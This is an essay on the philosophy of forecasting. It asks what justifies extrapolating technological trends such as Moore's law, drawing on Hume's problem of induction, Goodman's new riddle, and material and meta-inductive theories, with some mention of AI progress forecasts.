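# Extrapolating technological trends: what justifies forecasting future growth from past growth

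## What a trend forecast claims and what it takes for granted

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of some quantity and extends the curve to future dates. The trend is the regular change that the curve describes. Demographers extrapolate trends in birth rates, energy analysts in solar panels, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) in computing power and test scores. Some of these forecasts have been very accurate and others badly wrong. People still disagree about what, if anything, justifies expecting such a forecast to be accurate.

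### Moore's forecast

The most famous case comes from the chip industry. In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of semiconductor components. A chip, or integrated circuit, then held a few dozen components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) forecast how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Components on the same chip share the cost of the silicon and the package, but a larger circuit is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the number that minimized this cost was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw "no reason to believe" that the rate would not stay nearly constant for at least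 ten more years, which gave a forecast of 65,000 components in 1975.

The evidence consisted of five Fairchild devices. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, identified them using an old memo and a photograph, and EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives the component counts.

| Year | Components on the chip | Doublings since 1959 | Exact yearly doubling would give |
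|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1962 | 7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1963 | 18 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 1964 | 34 | 5.1 | 32 |
| 1965 | 58 | 5.9 | 64 |
| 1975, forecast | 65,000 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 1975, outcome | about 32,000 | 15 | 65,536 |

The arithmetic is short. Ten doublings multiply a number by 2 to the tenth power, which is 1,024, and 64 times 1,024 is 65,536.

A quantity that grows by the same percentage in every period grows exponentially. The percentage is its growth rate, here 100% a year, and the time it takes to double is its doubling time, here one year. If N₀ is the starting number and T is the doubling time in years, the number after t years is N = N₀ × 2^(t/T). A doubling time of two years corresponds to a growth rate of about 41% a year, not 50%, because the growth compounds. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂N = log₂N₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. Exponential growth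 therefore looks straight on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

The logarithmic scale is convenient, but it makes bold forecasts look modest. Moore's forecast ran from about 6 to 16 on the vertical axis. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, conceded that this rather obscure choice of scale made it hard to see that the line went from sixty to sixty thousand. The scale also makes it hard to see how much the forecast depends on the slope. The count grew by a factor of 1.7 between 1964 and 1965, and ten more years at that pace would have given about 12,000 components. It grew by a factor of 2.6 between 1962 and 1963, and ten years at that pace would have given more than 700,000. Moore's line averages the growth over the whole six years.

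The most complex chip on Moore's updated graph was a memory chip with about 32,000 components, half the number forecast. This meant nine doublings instead of the predicted ten. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) judged this a pretty good fit for a prediction of thousandfold growth and said he had not expected much precision. He told CBS News that the prediction was a "wild extrapolation" that turned out more accurate than it had any reason to be.

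Ten years after his first forecast, Moore made another, this time by separating the causes of past growth. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, started from the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 that yearly doubling implied. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines, which let more components fit in the same area, for about 32, which together make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly wasting less space between components. But the newest memory chips had hardly any wasted space left to remove, and Moore expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

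Cleverness accounted for between six and seven of the sixteen doublings since 1959. The other nine or so, spread over sixteen years, come to one every 21 months, which Moore rounded to get his new figure. The slowdown came sooner than he had predicted.

### The forecast as an argument

"Moore's law" is now a name for the whole pattern, which makes it sound like something one could look up in a physics textbook. Written out as an argument, the 1965 forecast has four premises:

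1. **Measurement:** the plotted numbers record the quantity accurately.
2. **Fit:** a particular curve, here an exponential with a doubling time of one year, describes those numbers.
3. **Continuation:** the same curve will go on holding until the date of the forecast.
4. **Meaning:** the value at the end of the curve amounts to what the forecaster says it amounts to.

If one of them is false the forecast can still come true, but only by luck.

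A trend forecast takes for granted that its data measure the growth it describes. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) found that the apparent regularity of Moore's trend depended heavily on which chips were counted. Moore's 1975 graph contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that he was plotting the frontier and left those chips out because hardly any came close to what the technology allowed. They would have fallen below the line. Leaving them out was defensible, but in 1977 Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two widely read magazines as a picture of circuit complexity in general, and readers saw nearly two decades of unbroken growth.

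The quantity that Moore's law describes also changed, from the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component, to the density of memory chips, and then to the speed of processors. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws that replaced one another. So a forecaster can keep a trend consistent with the data by changing what counts as a measurement, even in good faith.

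The forecast depends on the premise that the trend will continue, and Moore gave reasons to support it. At the spacing manufacturers already used, a quarter of a million components would fit on a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. A flat chip can shed heat from its surface. No law of chemistry or thermodynamics limited the share of chips that worked, and raising it would take only engineering effort. These are good reasons to think that someone *could* build a chip with 65,000 components. But the date of 1975 came only from extending the trend line, since none of these reasons favors 1975 over 1970 or 1990.

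Moore's trend was easy to interpret because it tracked roughly what he cared about, which was cheap components. Often the quantity on the graph is only a proxy for what the forecaster cares about. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, uses the example of water heating on a stove. After it has gone from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit without bubbling, one can still predict that it will boil at 212, but this requires already knowing the boiling point, which can't be read off the temperature trend.

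Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. Karnofsky doubts that anyone could define a scale of AI capability that experts would not fiercely dispute. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity may well fall along a straight line, but people cannot tell in advance which level of it corresponds to which level of skill at chess. An accurate forecast of a measure can therefore be useless for predicting the capability it was meant to represent.

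### Law, causes and rate

Unobserved cases can resemble observed ones in several ways. This weakens a defense people sometimes give of the continuation premise, that a trend forecast assumes nothing special because all of science assumes such resemblance.

Geologists have also debated whether past rates of change can be assumed to hold at other times. In the 1830s Charles Lyell argued that the earth's past should be explained by causes still at work today, acting with about the same force. Critics called this doctrine uniformitarianism. In a 1965 paper discussed in *Lyell, interrupted* (Dresow, 2026), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould separated it into two claims. The first is the assumption that the laws of nature are the same at all times and places. The second is a testable theory about the earth, "postulating uniformity of rates or material conditions". Gould kept the first, which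 every science takes for granted, and rejected the second as false.

Gould later accused Lyell of getting the doubtful claim past readers by presenting it with the safe one. Dresow thinks this underrates Lyell's readers. Roderick Murchison, a friend of Lyell's, accepted that nature's laws are constant but maintained in the same sentence that earlier ages had seen "causes in action of much greater intensity". T. H. Huxley used the example of a clock. Its pendulum swings evenly, but a clockmaker could make the hammer strike at irregular intervals, and the mechanism would still obey the same laws throughout.

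There is room for something between laws and rates. The geologist William Morris Davis, whom Dresow also quotes, wanted to trace effects to causes capable of producing them, without insisting that those causes had always worked at today's speed. That leaves three things that might stay the same:

- **Uniformity of law:** the laws of nature do not change. Silicon, light and electrons behave in 1985 as they did in 1965.
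- **Uniformity of causes:** the processes that produce the change remain at work. Chips go on getting larger, lines finer and packing tighter.
- **Uniformity of rate:** the change keeps its speed. The count doubles every year.

Moore's 1965 forecast depended on the rate of growth staying the same. The laws of physics had not changed by 1975, but one of the three causes of growth was nearly used up, and the rate fell. The rate can also change when the causes stay the same. Chipmakers used to introduce a new generation of manufacturing technology, with finer lines, about every three years. Moore recalls that once they recognised the pattern, they moved to every two years to get ahead of their competitors, so the same cause operated faster. A steady rate can also hide a change in the causes, as when an industry hires ever more researchers to maintain it.

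Two more of Moore's trend lines show the difference between a law and a rate. In 1975 he remarked that wafers, the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, had been growing about as fast as the chips and would probably continue to. A colleague at Intel later worked out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by the year 2000. A few years after that date, the industry was using wafers of about 12 inches, and the shortfall contradicted no law of physics. Moore drew the other line in 1995 to show that it could not hold. Chip revenue had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986. At the same growth it would reach 1% around 2005, 10% around 2025, and 100% by the middle of the century.

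David Hume argued that experience cannot prove even that the laws of nature will stay constant. If we assume that they will, they are still compatible with chip performance doubling next year, improving by a tenth as much, or not improving at all. The assumption therefore gives us no reason, by itself, to expect better chips.

### Who relies on trend forecasts

The chip industry was the first to rely heavily on Moore's trend line. Firms built production schedules around it, and an industry-wide roadmap eventually made its slope a formal goal. This is unusual for a forecast, because some of the people relying on it could also make it come true.

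Such lines are now common in AI. Joel Becker works at METR, a non-profit that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Becker (writing as joelbkr) thinks trust in regular progress underlies the scenario *AI 2027*, the goals and forecasts of the major AI companies, and the interest in METR's own graph. By Becker's count, that graph had about 20 effective data points, four times as many as Moore had but still too few to tell a real change of pace from noise.

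Some writers consider a long trend one of the best guides available. Karnofsky says so of cases like world population, where the measured quantity is the very thing one wants to know. Becker describes people who distrust the trend lines, make their own guesses, and eventually notice that the lines did better. This is testimony about a track record, which Becker doesn't offer as proof. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) criticizes the alternative, which is to guess when a trend will end. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates in several countries were about to level off, and the rates kept falling. They must level off eventually, but not necessarily when a forecaster feels they have fallen far enough.

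The opposite view is that a line with no explanation behind it is no evidence about the future. The LessWrong post *Alignment as function fitting* gives the core logical argument that data alone can't determine how a quantity behaves outside the range of the data, so any prediction there needs an extra assumption. This seems right, but it counts against Alexander's UN forecasters as much as against anyone who extends the line, because expecting the line to bend is also a prediction. The two camps disagree about where the extra assumption may come from, since trend followers will take it from the record of other trends, while sceptics want knowledge of the process.

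Moore's 1975 talk partly supports each view. The points on the graph still lay close to the old line, which showed the count doubling every year. Five more years at that rate would have multiplied the count by 32, whereas doubling every two years would multiply it by less than 6. Moore expected the slowdown because he knew what had produced the earlier growth. Mollick notes that this was partly insider knowledge, unavailable to an outsider with the same graph.

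But Moore's insider knowledge also made him get the timing wrong. He knew that Intel had two larger memory chips of the newest type on the way, so he predicted that the old rate would last about five more years. Stray particles from the packaging wiped out the stored data, which made the design useless as memory, and Intel never sold the larger chips. "I knew too much," Moore wrote. By 1995 he could see that actual growth since 1975 had been very close to what he would have predicted by extending the trends in chip area and line width and ignoring the products he expected.

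## The problem of induction and the principle that nature is uniform

Moore concluded in 1995 that he would have done better to extend two old trends than to rely on his knowledge of Intel's plans. People usually defend trend forecasting with cases like this, but these cases are also facts about the past. Using them to support the next forecast assumes that methods that have worked will keep working. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify such an assumption without circular reasoning.

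### Hume's argument

Hume published the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), book 1, part 3, section 6, and gave a shorter version in section 4 of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Henderson reconstructs it from both in *The Problem of Induction*. It starts with the everyday inference that the next loaf of bread will be nourishing because all the bread a person has eaten so far was. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, and examining the loaf more closely would not establish it. Someone who had never encountered gunpowder before could not tell by inspecting it that it explodes. People learn such connections only by repeatedly finding two things together.

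Hume thought that if we reason from the old loaves to the new one, we must use a further premise, that cases we have not observed must resemble those we have and that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". He recognised two kinds of argument that might support this premise, which is called the principle of uniformity.

Demonstrative arguments, such as proofs in geometry, establish conclusions that nobody can deny without contradiction. No such argument can prove that nature is uniform, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". We can imagine that bread will be poisonous tomorrow. It is also logically possible, though false, that the most economical chip had 64 components in both 1965 and 1975.

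Arguments from experience, which Hume called probable, cannot establish the principle of uniformity without assuming it. One such argument is that nature has been uniform so far, so presumably it will stay uniform. This infers unobserved cases from observed ones, which already requires the principle. Anyone who argues this way is, in Hume's words, "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question". A longer record does not help, because inferring the future from any record requires the same assumption.

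If these are the only two kinds of argument, then no argument supports the principle, and no chain of reasoning leads from past loaves to the next. Most readers have taken Hume to conclude that inductive inferences, from the observed to the unobserved, are unjustified. Some scholars think he was making a psychological claim, that habit rather than reasoning produces these inferences. He did not advise people to stop making them, and he thought the habit might well be more dependable than reason, which is slow and fallible.

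Salmon's *The Problem of Induction* extends the argument to every inference whose conclusion contains more than its premises. Trend extrapolation is one of these, because its conclusion concerns years that are not in the data. Salmon also shows what is wrong with using a method to justify itself. A crystal gazer could defend crystal gazing by looking into the ball and predicting that crystal gazing will succeed and the scientific method will fail. A forecaster who defends trend lines only by extrapolating their past success is making the same kind of circular argument.

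A forecaster could make the weaker claim that a trend will *probably* continue. Probability theory can support this claim, but only with a starting assumption. The simplest is that the order of the observations makes no difference, which statisticians call exchangeability. Henderson suggests that this is a natural way to formalise Hume's premise. If we also assume that all possible long-run frequencies of doubling are equally likely, then after six doublings in six years, the probability of a doubling in the seventh is (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 7/8. Exchangeability is reasonable for balls drawn from an urn and put back, but for a technology it means treating early and late years as interchangeable, which someone who expects a slowdown would deny.

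### What the principle would license

Suppose Hume's opponents had won and we could simply help ourselves to the principle of uniformity. It is less useful than one might expect.

Salmon imagines an urn from which people have drawn many balls, and every black one tasted of licorice. The conclusion that all the black balls in the urn taste of licorice follows validly from these draws and the added premise that any two balls in this urn with the same colour have the same flavour. This premise works because it is about this urn, this colour and this flavour. A general principle of uniformity would have to provide a premise this specific for every sound induction and for no unsound one.

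A weak version of the principle that nature is uniform does not justify forecasting that a trend will continue. Russell, in *Principle of induction*, an excerpt from *The Problems of Philosophy*, described the belief in uniformity as the belief that everything that happens is an instance of some general law without exceptions. That belief is compatible with Moore's chips continuing to improve and with their stopping in 1966. Broad (1920), in *The Relation Between Induction and Probability*, worked out a more precise version. If a particular swan is white, then it has some further property, perhaps being European, and every swan with that property is white. No observation could refute this, because any black swan can be said to lack the further property, and a property that nobody can find may be too minute to detect. Applied to Moore's count, Broad's principle guarantees that under some set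 of conditions the count always doubles every year, but the forecaster needs to know whether those conditions will still hold in 1970.

The principle is false if it means that every past pattern continues. Henderson's example is a person who has been under forty on every birthday so far. Each new birthday confirms the pattern but also brings the exception a year closer. Moore's line for chip revenue was a pattern of this sort. A worse problem is that past patterns can conflict. If chip revenue kept growing at its old rate and world output at its own slower one, chip revenue would eventually exceed the value of everything people produce. Such conflicts are unavoidable because any set of data fits many incompatible patterns, as Nelson Goodman argued in his "new riddle of induction."

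Broad had another objection, which I find the most telling against defending trend lines by appeal to science in general. Equally careful observations don't always yield equally probable conclusions, though they would if all inductions shared one big premise about nature. People confidently generalise from samples about the properties of silver or the colour of crows, but put little trust in a generalisation about the colour of billiard balls. The difference must come from something that varies between the cases.

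Elliott Sober argues that Hume moved mistakenly from "every inductive inference presupposes something" to "there is something that every inductive inference presupposes". This is like concluding that someone is the mother of everyone because everyone has a mother. *The Problem of Induction* (Norton 2020) quotes Sober's alternative to a general principle. Asked why past observations support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, we cite our theory of planetary motion, and if pressed about that theory we cite other observations and other theories. Sober did not think this refuted the sceptic, because present observations alone never support a belief about the future. But it does mean that a forecaster has to defend the specific claim that a particular growth rate should hold for a particular period.

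### Norton's local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science, goes further than Sober and thinks that Hume's problem disappears. On his "material theory", there are no universal rules of induction to justify; instead, facts about the particular domain justify each induction. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C may infer that all bismuth does, because chemical elements are generally uniform in their physical properties. There are exceptions, such as sulfur, which comes in several forms with different melting points. The same kind of inference may be worthless in another domain.

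So the form of the argument "the count has doubled every year, so it will double next year" doesn't by itself support the conclusion. Moore's 1975 argument comes closer to what Norton requires. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, which justified concluding that better packing would soon stop contributing much. But to forecast that lines would keep getting finer at the old pace, Moore needed a fact about how quickly manufacturers would go on making and paying for improvements, and chemistry doesn't provide one.

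Norton also requires the facts that license an inference to be true. Moore relied on two larger memory chips that Intel never sold, so on this account part of the 1975 forecast had no licence, even if it was reasonable for Moore to believe in those products. Norton accepts this because the theory concerns which facts support which conclusions, and leaves to others the question of what a person may reasonably believe. This result is uncomfortable for forecasters, because they cannot tell from their own perspective whether the facts they rely on are true or only reasonable to believe.

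The standard objection is that the facts that license inductions need support too. That support must come from further inductions, which need further facts to license them, and so on. John Worrall and Thomas Kelly both argued that this chain has to start somewhere. Someone who knew only particular observations would have no general fact to license a first induction.

Norton answers that scientists can assume the needed fact as a hypothesis before they have evidence for it. They must then find independent support for it or give up the inference. The supporting facts don't have to become ever more general, because results in different fields support one another. Norton's example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, Hermann Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, and found each time that when one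 capacity for work disappeared, another took its place. Separate experiments supported each case, such as James Joule's measurements of the heat produced by a given amount of work. Some of these relations of support are circular, but Norton thinks the circles are harmless unless they produce contradictions or leave the result undetermined. A rule that justifies itself fails this test, because crystal gazing could justify itself in the same way.

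A determined Humean will reply that the whole web consists of past evidence and ask why it should hold tomorrow. I don't think Norton has an answer that would persuade them, though he would say the question assumes that induction has a single justification, when it has only many local ones. Henderson also reports doubts about whether the theory can do without general rules.

For technology, the more practical difficulty is that the premises have little independent support. Scientists in several fields have cross-checked the conservation of energy for a century and a half. A premise such as "chipmakers will introduce finer lines every three years" was supported by only a few product generations when the industry moved to a two-year cycle. By Norton's standard, it was a hypothesis that still needed evidence, and so was any forecast that used it.

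### Reichenbach and the long run

Hans Reichenbach thought Hume's argument was unanswerable but looked for a reason to use induction anyway. He compared the situation to that of a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else can. The physician has a reason to operate even without being sure it will work.

Reichenbach took the aim of induction to be finding the limit of a frequency, which is the value that the share of some outcome approaches as observations accumulate. The "straight rule" is to expect the share observed so far to persist, within a small margin. If a limit exists, someone who follows this rule will eventually get as close to it as they like and stay that close. No method can find a limit that doesn't exist, so following the rule will eventually succeed if success is possible.

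We can apply this to a technology by recording whether the count doubled each year. Suppose it doubles every year for sixteen years and then never again. The limiting frequency of doublings is zero, and the straight rule's estimates converge to it. After sixteen years, a forecaster using the rule expects doublings in 100% of years. After 32 years, sixteen years after growth ended, the same forecaster expects them in half of all years, and after 160 years in a tenth. Reichenbach's guarantee holds throughout, but it would not have helped anyone who had to decide in year seventeen how large a factory to build.

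The guarantee also doesn't single out the straight rule, because other rules reach the same limit, including any that adds a correction which shrinks to zero as data accumulate. One such rule subtracts 3/*n* from the observed share after *n* years. If we treat Moore's evidence as six doublings in six years, the straight rule gives ten more doublings by 1975 and about 65,000 components. The corrected rule gives a share of one half, hence five doublings and about 2,000 components. After 300 years the two rules would differ by only a hundredth, and in the long run they are equally good. Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is simpler to handle and carries the smallest risk. It is simpler, but that gives no reason to think that 65,000 is nearer the truth.

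Reichenbach also compared induction to fishing in unexplored waters, where it is better to cast the net than to be certain of catching nothing. Marc Lange objected that this assumes there is nothing to lose by trying. A manufacturer that prepares for thousandfold growth and gets thirtyfold growth has spent a lot of money on preparations it did not need.

### Schurz's track records

Reichenbach argued that even if a soothsayer really could predict the future, we would still need induction to find this out, by checking the soothsayer's record. Gerhard Schurz developed this idea into a method called meta-induction, which applies induction to the success of forecasting methods.

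A meta-inductive forecaster collects the predictions of all available methods, scores each method as results come in, and predicts a weighted average. A method's weight depends on how far its success rate exceeds that of the weighted average. For chips, the methods might be extending the past trend, assuming a gradual slowdown, asking a panel of engineers, and repeating last year's figure. Without assuming that nature is uniform, Schurz uses theorems from machine learning to show that the weighted average's success rate approaches that of the best method in the pool, whatever the data turn out to be.

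This seems to conflict with the "no free lunch" theorems. *Introduction to the Special Issue*, from a journal issue devoted to Schurz's work, explains that all prediction methods that use no information about the future do equally well when averaged over every logically possible sequence of events. Schurz holds that the conflict is only apparent. In each sequence, meta-induction does nearly as well as the best available method. Most possible sequences are so disorderly that no method does well, so coming close to the best one achieves little in them.

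Schurz's guarantee also applies in the short run, but it is weak. With *m* methods and *n* scored rounds, and success measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the weighted average can fall short of the best method by up to √(*m*/*n*). For four methods and sixteen yearly rounds, that is 0.5, or half the scale. Reducing the possible shortfall to 0.1 takes 400 rounds. A forecaster can reach that number by pooling many technologies, but the guarantee then applies only to total success across the pool, and the forecasts for a particular technology, such as chips, might still fail.

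The argument so far gives no particular reason to favour trend lines. Schurz adds a second step, arguing that ordinary induction has been the most successful method to date and that meta-induction therefore justifies preferring it now. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, objects that this step needs a premise about how closely the two strategies agree. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, replies that a weaker premise is enough. Tom Sterkenburg had argued earlier that the step justifies ordinary induction for the next round at most, because a meta-inductive forecaster would abandon ordinary induction if it began to fail.

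I think Sterkenburg's point matters for technology because, if the rounds are yearly, a good record supports using the trend line for next year's figure, after which the weights change. Someone who publishes a ten-year forecast commits to the line before any of those corrections can happen. Scoring ten-year forecasts directly would avoid this, but each technology would then provide only one new independent round per decade.

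People may also disagree about the scores, because they may disagree about the past record itself, as Pitts (2023) points out in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*. For example, Mollick found that the smoothness of Moore's law depended on which chips people counted, so a different selection would have changed the trend line's score. Still, meta-induction fits Becker's account of people who came to respect the trend lines after the lines predicted better than their own guesses. It supports giving the lines more weight for as long as their predictions remain better.

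### Why Hume's argument favours neither side

Hume's argument that the past gives no reason to expect the future to resemble it applies equally to forecasts that growth will continue and forecasts that it will slow. People sometimes use it to rebut only the first kind. But someone who expects a technology to level off is also relying on the past, either on earlier technologies that leveled off or on physical limits that scientists know about from past experiments. A critic therefore can't use Hume to reject an extrapolation of Moore's law and then cite thermodynamics to show that growth must slow.

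Expecting patterns to break is no safer than expecting them to continue. Salmon described a counter-inductive rule, on which whatever has usually happened will not happen next time. The rule's failures support it, because it implies that a method that has usually failed will succeed next time. The United Nations forecasters who kept predicting an end to falling birth rates probably had better reasons than this. But the belief that a trend is "overdue" to end relies on much the same reasoning, since each year the trend continues seems to strengthen the belief.

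Hume's argument does not recommend a neutral forecast in the middle of the range either, because the middle depends on how the range is measured. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a quantity will double every one to three years, and treats all doubling times in that range as equally likely. The midpoint is two years, which gives five doublings in a decade and growth by a factor of 32. Another forecaster with the same information treats all growth rates from one third of a doubling to one doubling a year as equally likely. The midpoint is now two thirds of a doubling a year, which gives about hundredfold growth over the decade, roughly three times the first forecast. Philosophers have known since the nineteenth century that giving equal probability to alternatives one cannot choose between leads to such inconsistencies.

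### Whether technological change makes the past a worse guide

A more limited scepticism would escape this symmetry if it gave reasons to distrust some forecasts more than others. Ćirković and Walker (2021) offer such a scepticism in *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be*. They think we have reason to disbelieve that nature is uniform, whereas Hume gives us a reason to suspend judgement. They argue that as technology advances, intentional action affects, or could affect, more of the universe, including through side effects such as global warming, and that whatever intentional action can affect is harder to predict. They conclude that our ability to predict will decline.

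Ćirković and Walker's main example is Halley's comet. In 1945 astronomers could forecast its 1986 approach to the sun, 41 years ahead. A forecast made in 2020 for its next approach, on July 28, 2061, covers the same length of time and uses better instruments and methods. Ćirković and Walker still think the later forecast deserves less confidence, because by 2061 many more countries and companies will be able to knock a comet off course. They concede that the chance of anyone doing so is small.

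One objection is that Ćirković and Walker's argument against induction itself relies on induction, from the past growth of technology and the poor record of social science. They answer that a weather forecaster can predict, without contradiction, that the weather will become harder to forecast. That seems right, but it also means that their claim is empirical and needs evidence of a kind that Hume's argument did not.

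The evidence they give is mostly indirect. For example, climate projections for 2100 vary more between social and economic scenarios than between physical models. But researchers designed those scenarios to differ, so the spread indicates how much human choices could matter. It doesn't show how badly someone would forecast those choices or whether such forecasts used to be better.

The premise that intention makes things less predictable has exceptions too. A room with a thermostat has a more predictable temperature than the street outside. Ćirković and Walker themselves say that most predictions in physics concern apparatus that physicists built to keep out disturbances. The chip industry turned Moore's trend into a schedule and worked to meet it, which probably made the trend steadier.

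The argument has a further gap when applied to technology forecasts. A comet can become less predictable when it comes within reach of human action, but the number of components on a chip has depended on human decisions from the start. If such trends are becoming less reliable, it must be for another reason, such as that inventions now arrive faster or cause larger changes. Ćirković and Walker argue that nobody can predict the course of technology with much precision, and that beings more intelligent than humans might one day direct it. The first has presumably been true for as long as there has been technology, so it would not explain why trends are becoming less reliable. The second, if it happened, would be a good reason to distrust old trends, but it is itself a forecast about technology.

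Ćirković and Walker admit that they have no precise measure of predictability and doubt that one is possible. A rough measure would be enough to check whether forecasting has become harder. Someone could take forecasts of the same kind of quantity, made in different decades but looking equally far ahead, and compare their errors with those of a simple rule, such as extending the previous ten years' growth. The errors would have to be measured in doublings or percentages, so that they did not grow merely because the quantities did. If technological change is making the past a worse guide, the simple rule's errors should have grown over the decades, especially in the fields that new technology disrupted most.

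Even then, the result would be wider uncertainty in both directions. Ćirković and Walker themselves criticize a United Nations projection of world population to the year 2300 for allowing too little change, since it assumes that the maximum human lifespan will hardly increase in three centuries.

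## Why the data alone do not pick out one curve

Even if we could prove that past patterns continue, a forecaster would still have to decide which pattern the data contain. The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out this problem, known as the new riddle of induction, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

### Grue emeralds and straight lines

Goodman invented a colour word, "grue". With 2030 as the cutoff date, an emerald is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we project "green", we expect emeralds first dug up in 2031 to be green, but if we project "grue", we expect them to be blue. Both predictions rest on the same evidence and use the same form of inference.

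Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with. He was answering the natural objection that "grue" is a trick word because its definition mentions one. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green" but not "grue", since green things would be those that are grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

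Growth curves raise the same problem as grue emeralds, but with descriptions that people actually use. The three kinds of growth that matter most for technology forecasts differ in how the growth rate depends on the size already reached.

| Growth | Formula | Growth rate as N rises | What changes by the same amount each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | N = N₀e^(rt) | stays at r | log N |
| Sigmoid | N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − tₘ))) | falls, as r(1 − N/K) | log(N/(K − N)) |
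| Hyperbolic | N = C/(t₀ − t)^k | rises, in proportion to N^(1/k) | 1/N^(1/k) |

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first, then flattens towards a ceiling, K. It is steepest at its inflection point, tₘ, where N is half of K. A hyperbola has no ceiling. Its growth rate rises with N, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and N becomes infinite at date t₀. *End of the world in 2026?* derives the hyperbola's formula from exponential growth by letting the growth rate depend on N.

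The last column shows the connection with Goodman. Each curve is a straight line under some description, so data that follow any of them are perfectly uniform in one respect. For a hyperbola with k = 1, 1/N falls by the same amount each year. If N is the number of people on earth, 1/N is proportional to the amount of land per person. In 1960 about 3 billion people shared nearly 53 million square miles of land, or about 11 acres each. If population grew hyperbolically towards infinity in 2026, each person's share would shrink by the same amount every year, about a sixth of an acre, until nothing was left. Someone who expects the growth rate to stay the same and someone who expects land per person to keep shrinking by the same amount each year both assume that the future will resemble the past, but they can't both be right for long.

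### Moore's chips again

The early part of a growth curve reveals little about its shape. The table compares three curves drawn through the data for the five chips behind Moore's 1965 forecast. The exponential is Moore's own. The sigmoid starts with the same doubling time of one year but levels off at 1,000 components. The hyperbola is (40/(40 − s))^25.84, where s is the number of years since 1959, and it reaches infinity in 1999.

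| Year | Components on the chip | Exponential | Sigmoid, ceiling 1,000 | Hyperbola, infinite in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | 7 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 1963 | 18 | 16 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| 1964 | 34 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| 1965 | 58 | 64 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
| 1975 | about 32,000 | 65,536 | 985 | about 540,000 |

From 1962 to 1965, the exponential and the sigmoid typically miss the real counts by about 11%, and the hyperbola by about 13%. Their forecasts for 1975 differ by a factor of more than 500. The sigmoid fits slightly better than the others when measured by the sum of squared errors on a logarithmic scale, but the exponential would have fit better if the 1965 chip had held six more components.

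A sigmoid with the same start as an exponential lies about 1% below it when the exponential reaches 1% of the sigmoid's ceiling, and about 9% below when it reaches 10%. Moore's chips were scattered around the line by 6% to 13%, so a forecaster could not have detected a ceiling until the count was at least a tenth of the way there, and would have needed several points beyond that to be confident. A ceiling of 100,000 would have lowered the 1965 figure by less than a tenth of a percent.

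Moore's five data points in 1965 did not rule out a ceiling of 1,000 components per chip. The reason to doubt such a ceiling was his engineering argument that far more would fit.

### Entrenchment and simplicity

Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used words in the past. They have often projected "green" from observed things to unobserved ones, but have never seriously projected "grue". Goodman called frequently projected predicates like "green" entrenched, and held that when two projections conflict, we should reject the one whose predicate is much less entrenched.

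Entrenchment resolves the emerald case, at least as a description of what careful people do, though it leaves open why past use should be a guide to the truth, which is a form of Hume's problem. It doesn't help much with growth curves, because more than one of them is entrenched. Bankers have projected exponentials for centuries. Biologists have projected sigmoids for populations of bacteria and fruit flies, and epidemiologists have projected them for the total number of cases in an epidemic. A forecaster therefore can't use the history of the words to decide whether chips are more like savings or more like fruit flies.

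The other common answer is to prefer the simplest curve. An exponential has two adjustable parameters, a starting value and a rate, and a sigmoid has a third, its ceiling. Counting parameters therefore favours Moore's exponential, which did much better than the sigmoid in the table. But a hyperbola with k fixed at 1 also has only two parameters, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. Simplicity also depends on how the curve is described, as Goodman's example suggests. A sigmoid looks complicated when written as a formula for N, but it can also be described simply by saying that growth slows in proportion to the room used up.

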